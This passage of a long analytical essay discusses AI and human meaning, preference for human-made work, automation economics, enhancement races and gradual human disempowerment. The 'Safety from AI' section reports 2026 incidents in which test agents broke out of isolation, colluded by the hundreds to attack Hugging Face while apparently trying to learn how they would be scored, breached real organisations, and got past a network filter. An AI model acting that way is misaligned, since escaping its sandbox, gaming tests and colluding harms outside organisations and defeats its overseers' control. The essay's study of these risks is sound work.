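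Bostrom thinks pleasure and beauty could be intense enough to make up for some loss of meaning. AI systems could also set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. Climbing Everest is a good model for such challenges. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, his utopians could ask to appear at the summit, but people can already hire a helicopter and know that it doesn't count as climbing the mountain.

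Some people will want more than a challenge that a machine has designed for them. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good and succeed in producing some of it, and people whose efforts made no difference would not meet this condition. Bostrom replies that a person can also love and appreciate what is good, and he wonders why that would not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh great pleasure against a shortage of meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the people in his utopia are better off than the readers are.

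Deep redundancy may also be less complete than it looks, because some acts only count if a particular person does them, however capable machines become. An AI system could write a better apology than a man who has hurt his sister, but she wants one from him. Nobody else can keep his promises for him or take his place as a friend of thirty years. The knitted jumper is another example, because it would not be the same gift to the grandson if a machine had made it.

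Much of deep redundancy also depends on people accepting radical enhancement. Study becomes pointless only for someone willing to have knowledge edited into her brain. A person who refused would still have to study Portuguese to speak it, though she would know she was choosing the slower way.

### Whether people prefer what humans make

A gift matters because of who gave it. Experiments suggest that people extend something of this attitude to strangers.

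*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. AI systems wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that a human had used AI to write a reply thought less of it. The difference between labels came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people want someone to feel something on their behalf.

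A study of poetry found a similar result. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by famous poets from a chatbot's imitations. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but otherwise tended to prefer the AI poems. Most participants were not regular readers of poetry, so experts might do better.

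In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy than if there were many. When AI was involved, being the only copy added just 21%. Imas thinks AI work seems endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies. The experiment measures how much people will pay for rarity, which is only one reason for wanting human work.

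All of these preferences depend on labels that say whether the work is human or AI. Many buyers cannot tell the difference themselves, so sellers have an incentive to lie, and the preferences will protect human artists and writers only if people can trust the labels. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before it turned out to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual replica. Attitudes could also change. Study participants in 2024 and 2025 had only a few years' experience of AI poems and sympathetic chatbots, and people who grow up with them may care less whether a human is involved.

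### Agar's social economy

In *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019), Agar bases his proposal for a two-part economy on a preference for human company. Efficiency would matter most in the digital part, and the social part would put "humanness" first, in the words of Penguin Random House's summary of the book.

Agar (2019), in *Is there a social solution to automation?*, welcomes a future in which machines fly passenger jets and perform heart surgery, and sees no reason to put up with clumsy human pilots. People who would have become pilots could do work in which contact with another person is part of the service, such as teaching, nursing or making coffee. A barista who asks how a customer's day is going may only be following company rules, but Agar thinks the question would mean nothing coming from a machine. He would also keep human astronauts because, although robots collect data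 more cheaply, no robot can tell a satisfying story about what it is like to climb a mountain on Mars.

The proposal follows the same reasoning as his preference for external tools. People hand over the tasks that matter for their results and keep the ones that matter for the interaction between people. In another article, Agar (2019) adds that service jobs have a political benefit because they bring together people of different classes and backgrounds who would otherwise never meet.

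The empathy experiments support Agar's point about the barista, since the same words meant more to people who thought a human had written them. But his examples are not equally strong. A customer in a hurry may want coffee without conversation, and a man who cannot sleep at 3 a.m. may prefer a chatbot's sympathy to none. The sociologist Allison Pugh studies what she calls connective labour, in which a worker makes another person feel seen. She told the Stanford Center on Longevity that a machine can perform the skill but cannot replace the relationship. She also found that employers are already eroding this work in the pursuit of efficiency. Cheaper services may therefore displace human work even if it has the value Agar describes.

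Alex Beattie, reviewing Agar's *How To Be Human In The Digital Economy* in New Zealand Books, objects that Agar never explains why work should be central to being human. Beattie does his own favourite tasks, such as writing, best alone, and he argues that an economy built on human contact would favour extroverts. He also doubts that drivers and hospitality workers on several short-term contracts find their jobs humanising. A government could address this last objection by improving pay and conditions. The bias towards extroverts is a more serious problem, because a shy accountant who loses her job to a machine may hate being a barista.

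Some roles may stay human for a reason other than preference. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* adds "moral limits", meaning tasks that might need a person's moral judgement. Sentencing a criminal is a plausible example. A prisoner might reasonably object to a machine's sentence, even one more consistent than a judge's, because he thinks another person should be accountable for it.

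### Whether people would pay for human work

Imas thinks that Agar's kind of economy could emerge without much planning. He calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. He compares the change to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites a study in which Diego Comin and colleagues attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

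If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on what richer people buy now. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. He says relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools and hospitals employ people mainly for skills that machines have lacked until now. Nobody knows how many parents would pay extra for a human teacher if a machine taught better.

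Trammell sets out the strongest version of the optimistic case before rejecting it. Let K be the quantity of goods that machines make and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that a person's satisfaction is:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This person can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) but at most 1 from human services (L). Each extra unit of K adds less satisfaction than the one before. In a competitive market, prices follow the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human workers rises from about 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more adds very little.

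Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because machines will invent new goods rather than just make more of the same ones. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because rivals kept developing other drinks, even though nobody else can sell Coca-Cola itself. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses and yurts and would spend their money on singers, but people bought cars and smartphones instead.

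Time is his other main reason. Suppose that a person spends a fraction L of her time on human company or performances and the rest on what machines provide, whose quality is N:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

In this model, an hour with people is worth 1 and an hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once an hour with machines is worth more than 1, she chooses no human services, even free ones. This is too extreme for friendship, since people don't compare each hour with a friend to an hour of television, but it is quite plausible for strangers paid to entertain or serve.

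A lasting taste for human performers has kept many musicians in work, but that work accounts for only a tiny part of national income. The economist Adam Ozimek told EIG (2026) that there are more musicians today than ever, although recordings have replaced live music in many places. But the American population is also about 15 times what it was in 1850, when the data begin. Trammell notes that wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of the American economy.

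Imas claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He accepts that workers' share of income may fall, and worries that poorer countries, which rely on making ordinary goods for rich ones, may not benefit. Trammell thinks wages could rise even while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. They disagree more about how much of a much larger income people will spend on human services than about whether people will want them.

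### Activities that nobody pays for

A grandmother might spend 40 hours knitting a jumper. A professional charging $20 an hour would have to ask $800 for the same work, before the cost of the wool. She would need to sell 50 jumpers a year to earn $40,000, when a machine-made one costs a small fraction of $800. A few knitters could manage this by selling to the rich. Knitting would still be worth doing for the rest, but they could not make a living from it.

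Bostrom avoids this problem by assuming that abundance reaches everyone. Agar distrusts the usual proposal for achieving that, a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. According to New Zealand Books, he thinks it would deepen the division between those who own the machines and those whose jobs the machines have taken. He would rather protect jobs. But protecting a barista's job requires either customers who will pay to be served by a person or a government subsidy, and the subsidy, like a basic income, would have to be funded largely by the owners of the machines.

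Games provide little evidence about what people would do without an income. Nearly all of Chess.com's members play in their spare time, and Lee Sedol could afford to retire at 36. A warehouse worker who loses his job may value chess as much as ever but have no time to play because he is looking for work.

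## Whether accepting AI superiority removes the reason to race

A person with a secure income can enjoy chess without caring that her phone plays it better. If people took the same attitude to everything AI does better, they might lose interest in radical enhancement, depending on why they wanted it.

Accepting that machines perform better could slow the race to enhance, in which people alter their brains or bodies to keep up with AI or with one another. But it might speed up the race among companies and governments to build more capable AI if people who no longer minded being outperformed also stopped objecting to the systems that outperform them.

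### What acceptance means

Accepting AI superiority means granting that machines perform better than any human at some tasks, perhaps at nearly all intellectual ones. This is a claim about results, which people can check by comparing test scores or counting missed cancers. It doesn't imply that machines are worth more than people or should make people's decisions. An accountant knows far better than his client how much tax she will owe, but that doesn't make his life worth more than hers or give him the right to decide which of her children inherits the house.

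In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that the word "superhuman" blurs this distinction. At a conference in 2023 she challenged the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who uses the term for a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She argues that in ordinary English, superhuman means "human, but more so". Superman flies, but he also loves, grieves and doubts as people do. We don't call cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, although both are faster than any runner. If doing a task better were enough, Britain's wartime code-breaking computer Colossus would have been superhuman in the 1940s.

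She worries that people will start to judge themselves by the same standard. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and by that measure a woman who spends the day playing with her child has done nothing intelligent.

Part of Vallor's case rests on her view that AI systems have no experiences. Bengio asked her why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain does, and nobody can yet rule out conscious machines. But her point about worth would hold even if machines were conscious. A chess champion is conscious and plays better than his neighbour, but few people think his life counts for more. If Agar's argument about post-persons is right, beings whose powers of reasoning vastly exceed ours would be an exception.

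Whether better performance should bring authority is more contentious. The online critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand over control to AI that shared human goals could be a grave mistake. Someone who accepts that a machine makes better decisions has a reason to follow its advice, but she also needs a way to check whether its goals match hers and to take the decision back if they don't. People already delegate decisions to doctors and pension funds on those terms.

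### Standing and meaning

The best argument for accepting AI superiority is that nobody enhances themselves to outrun a car. Cars overtook runners more than a century ago, and people now drive to get places but still run when they want to. Runners compare their times with those of other runners, and no marathon winner feels humiliated because cars are faster.

Accepting AI superiority could answer Chalmers's fear that being inferior to machines would make people's lives less significant. If AI is better than everyone at physics, a physicist's rank among her colleagues stays the same. But her acceptance alone cannot secure her standing, because most of the people around her would have to accept AI superiority too. If her university respects only results and the machine produces them, her own peace of mind will not change how the university treats her.

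Acceptance also helps people who find meaning in an activity itself. Vallor cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed in 1984 that microwave ovens had led people to value cooking as a creative and social practice. Acceptance helps less when someone's purpose was to be the best. Lee Sedol accepted that he could not defeat the strongest Go programs, and he retired. He no longer had any reason to race, but he had also lost that purpose, and an implant that supplied the winning moves would not have restored it.

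### Income

The comparison with cars doesn't hold when people do the activity for a living. The translator who lost her work to AI may readily accept that the system is better than she is, but she still has to pay the rent.

Enhancement might not help the translator either. Suppose an AI system can do a day of her work for $2. Unless clients want a human translator, they have no reason to pay her more than $2 a day. An enhancement that doubled her speed would raise that to $4. Merging with a machine might make her much faster, but her clients could use the machine without her.

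This also matters for whole economies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. It also presents a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones, but then collapse before machines can do everything. The model is only an illustration, but it suggests that workers could feel comfortable with AI for years and have little warning before their wages fell.

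### Rivalry with other people

Amira and Ben, the two lawyers competing for one promotion, each did better by taking a harmful drug, whatever the other did. Now suppose an AI system is a better lawyer than either of them, and let s be how much each minds this. The drug cannot bring them up to the system's level, so each loses s in every outcome.

| | Ben refrains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Amira refrains** | 3 − s, 3 − s | 1 − s, 4 − s |
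| **Amira enhances** | 4 − s, 1 − s | 2 − s, 2 − s |

If Ben refrains, Amira gains by taking the drug:

(4 − s) − (3 − s) = 1

If Ben takes it, she gains the same amount:

(2 − s) − (1 − s) = 1

The term s cancels out of each lawyer's decision about the drug. If both accept the machine's superiority, s falls to zero and they are happier, but they still take the drug because the firm ranks them against each other.

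Acceptance would matter more if the drug appealed to them partly because it made them feel closer to the machine. Let r be the value of that feeling. Amira's gain from the drug is then 1 + r, and acceptance removes only r, so she still gains 1. For a retired lawyer with no rival, the drug's cost in the same example exceeds its other benefits by 1, so her gain is r − 1. If r is 2, she takes the drug, but once she accepts that the machine is better, r falls to zero and she has no reason to take it. Acceptance therefore settles the choice for people who compare themselves only with machines.

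AI could also end the lawyers' rivalry by doing so much of the work that the firm stops promoting anyone. That may take a while because, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. Nobody trains to outrun a car, but racing drivers train hard to beat drivers whose cars are about as fast as theirs. Similarly, if two lawyers used the same AI system, a small difference in their own abilities might still decide who got the job. As the AI took over more of the work, that difference would matter less, and an ambitious lawyer would do better to spend her money on a better system than on an enhancement drug.

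Armed forces already have a similar reason to prefer drones to enhanced soldiers. Accepting AI superiority would strengthen that reason and so intensify the race to build AI.

### Whether people would keep their influence

The most serious objection to relying on acceptance is that people who are no longer needed for production may also lose their say in how society works, even if they are comfortable with being outperformed.

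Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. One is that people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other, easier to overlook, is that both need people to run. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Its soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated and active citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

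AI could remove this dependence one step at a time. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to a firm that lets AI decide. A government that earns most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a fall in workers' wages, and a police force that relies on AI surveillance needs fewer officers who might object. Elections could continue, but voters would have less to bargain with. All this could happen without an AI system rebelling or any person wanting the result. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people can now veto a political order by withdrawing their contribution to it. A strike has little force if machines can do the strikers' work.

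The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or other resources and so depends less on its citizens' work. Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, are fairly rich and spend much of their oil money on their citizens, although *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI that uses the same comparison, wrongly claims that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. But their citizens have little say in government, which makes them a good example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose control. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy.

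Norway also has a great deal of oil but is still a democracy, and it had strong democratic institutions long before it found the oil. A state that no longer needs its citizens economically may therefore be less dangerous to them if their political rights are already secure, which is a reason to strengthen those rights before AI replaces much human work. But Norway still taxes its citizens' work, so it does not show that rights would survive if nearly all work disappeared.

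In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter argued that power would end up with a few humans, because shareholders would still receive the profits of companies run by AI and could spend them as they liked. This may well be the more likely outcome, but it would do little for the translator, who owns no shares. Bales makes a related point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, arguing that even if AI systems would gain power in a takeover, it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose it.

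People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society becoming powerless with little opposition. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. He expects today's threatened workers to organise better than the Luddites did because many of them are highly skilled. He also thinks countries will diverge and that Europe's stronger social protections could soften the shock there.

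He is probably right that people will resist. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and resistance gets harder as employers and governments need people less. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios needed them to make programmes. His argument is best read as a reason for people to act while they still have that leverage.

Another reply is that everyone could have an AI adviser that faithfully represented their interests and warned them in time. One of the paper's co-authors responded to this in a comment on the blogger Zvi's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat that might negotiate peace or make ever more elaborate threats. He thought the main question was whether people find it easier or harder to cooperate when everyone gets smarter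 together, and he wasn't certain.

If greater intelligence does not make cooperation easier, a population of enhanced people could drift into powerlessness as easily as an unenhanced one. To prevent this, enhancement would also have to make people useful enough for firms and governments to need them again, which moderate enhancement is unlikely to do. Even uploading might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that competition among uploaded minds would leave an economy made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Most of humanity would have no influence in that economy either.

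People who accept AI's superiority still have a reason to worry about losing political power. That worry is a poor reason to enhance themselves, and a better reason to make sure that people's rights do not depend on their usefulness. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loss would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

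### Safety from AI

Accepting that an AI system is a better planner does not protect anyone from its plans. Altman and Musk want people to merge with machines partly because they fear a conflict between the two. If developers could make AI safe, this motive would disappear without anyone having to be enhanced.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, expected people to learn how to control AI far cleverer than themselves. He was replying to Bostrom, who wanted to delay human-level AI until they knew how. Agar accepted that nobody had solved this problem, but he distinguished unsolved problems that people should expect to solve from those that they should not. In 2016 nobody could build an electric car that went 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers knew roughly how to improve batteries, whereas nobody had any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar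 thought that controlling AI was the same kind of problem as improving batteries.

Agar's main reason was that AI systems would learn to act in the world gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar called such systems clumsy agents. If a clumsy agent built to study cancer decided to give people the disease, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its operators would notice. They could then rewrite its program, much as parents correct a child. As the systems became more skilled, they would also keep one another in check, as members of a human community do.

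He admitted that a small risk of extinction would remain, but compared it to the risk of a heart attack during a morning jog, which people reasonably accept because exercise is good for them. He argued that the benefits of AI, such as better cancer treatments, would likewise justify the risk. But an AI company, unlike a jogger, also endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

The events of 2026 provide mixed evidence on these predictions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An independent METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into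 three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Nobody reported that these systems wanted to harm humanity, and the companies were able to stop them and change their procedures. To that extent people got another try, as Agar had predicted. But the agents were competent at computer intrusion, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, though on Agar's account they should have restrained each other. In September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, even though the company had strengthened its controls.

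Agar's picture of programmers rewriting faulty lines of code is also outdated. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes modern AI systems as mostly enormous sets of numbers that people cannot interpret. Developers can retrain a system that misbehaves, but they cannot find the faulty instruction and delete it. Agar's conclusion could still be right, but the incidents undermine two of his reasons for it, that early agents would be too clumsy to do much harm and that they would police one another.

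His argument matters to the rest of his position because he allows radical enhancement if nothing else could prevent an apocalypse. The less confident people are that AI can be made safe, the harder it is to rule out that exception, unless they have some other way to prevent disaster.

### Sharing income and reserving decisions for people

If people accept AI superiority but still worry about money and power, governments could address those worries directly. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, so the public would share in the income from AI. It recommends passing the tax soon, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

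A tax like this could support the translator whether or not she accepted being outperformed. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money, while people who live on state payments depend on the government. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs.

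Laws could also reserve some decisions for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments could extend the principle to prison sentences, dismissals or police raids, and restrict what AI systems may own.

A law can more easily require a person to sign off on a decision than to understand it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and that a country with strict rules could fall behind one without them. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A stopgap could still be very valuable if it preserved people's ability to correct mistakes until they found something better.

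### Limiting AI instead of upgrading people

People could also decide not to build machines that outperform them at nearly everything. Aguirre wants governments to prevent any AI system from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these can be extremely useful. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent in one field but neither general nor autonomous, so Aguirre would class it as a tool. A system with all three could replace a worker completely and would be very hard to control.

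He proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI systems, along with strict liability for harm caused by the most dangerous ones. He thinks inspectors could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps.

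This fits with Agar's advice to pursue cures and discoveries through tools. It would disappoint transhumanists, because human upgrades and mind uploading are among the things Aguirre thinks people hope to get from superintelligence. He considers both double-edged, but thinks cures for disease and a halt to ageing would be largely good. He argues that people can get the beneficial technologies from AI tools, though perhaps later. The delay would harm people who are dying now.

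Companies and governments have strong motives to keep racing. Aguirre says that companies want a share of what the world now pays its workers, in an economy of about $100 trillion a year, and that governments fear a rival might gain a decisive military advantage. He thinks they are mistaken because a superintelligent system would take power from whoever built it. If they believed him, they would have much less reason to race. But a government that thought it could control such a system would still want to build it first.

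In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate on how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both men had argued for merging with machines. Altman's 2017 argument assumed that superhuman AI probably could not be stopped, and he may still believe that, since pacing AI does not mean stopping it. But if companies can choose how fast AI improves, people have less reason to rush into surgery to keep up with it.

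Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. As with Amodei's proposals, superhuman AI would still arrive, though perhaps later or under closer supervision. Under Aguirre's limits, people would never have to keep pace with a general superhuman AI unless they later decided to build one.

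Limits on AI would not end the race to enhance, and could intensify part of it, because gains in human ability would stay valuable for longer. If machines could not replace lawyers, firms would go on promoting them, and Amira and Ben would still have a reason to take the drug. A country that limited AI would still need to restrain competition between people, for example by limiting working hours, if it wanted its citizens to be free to refuse enhancement.
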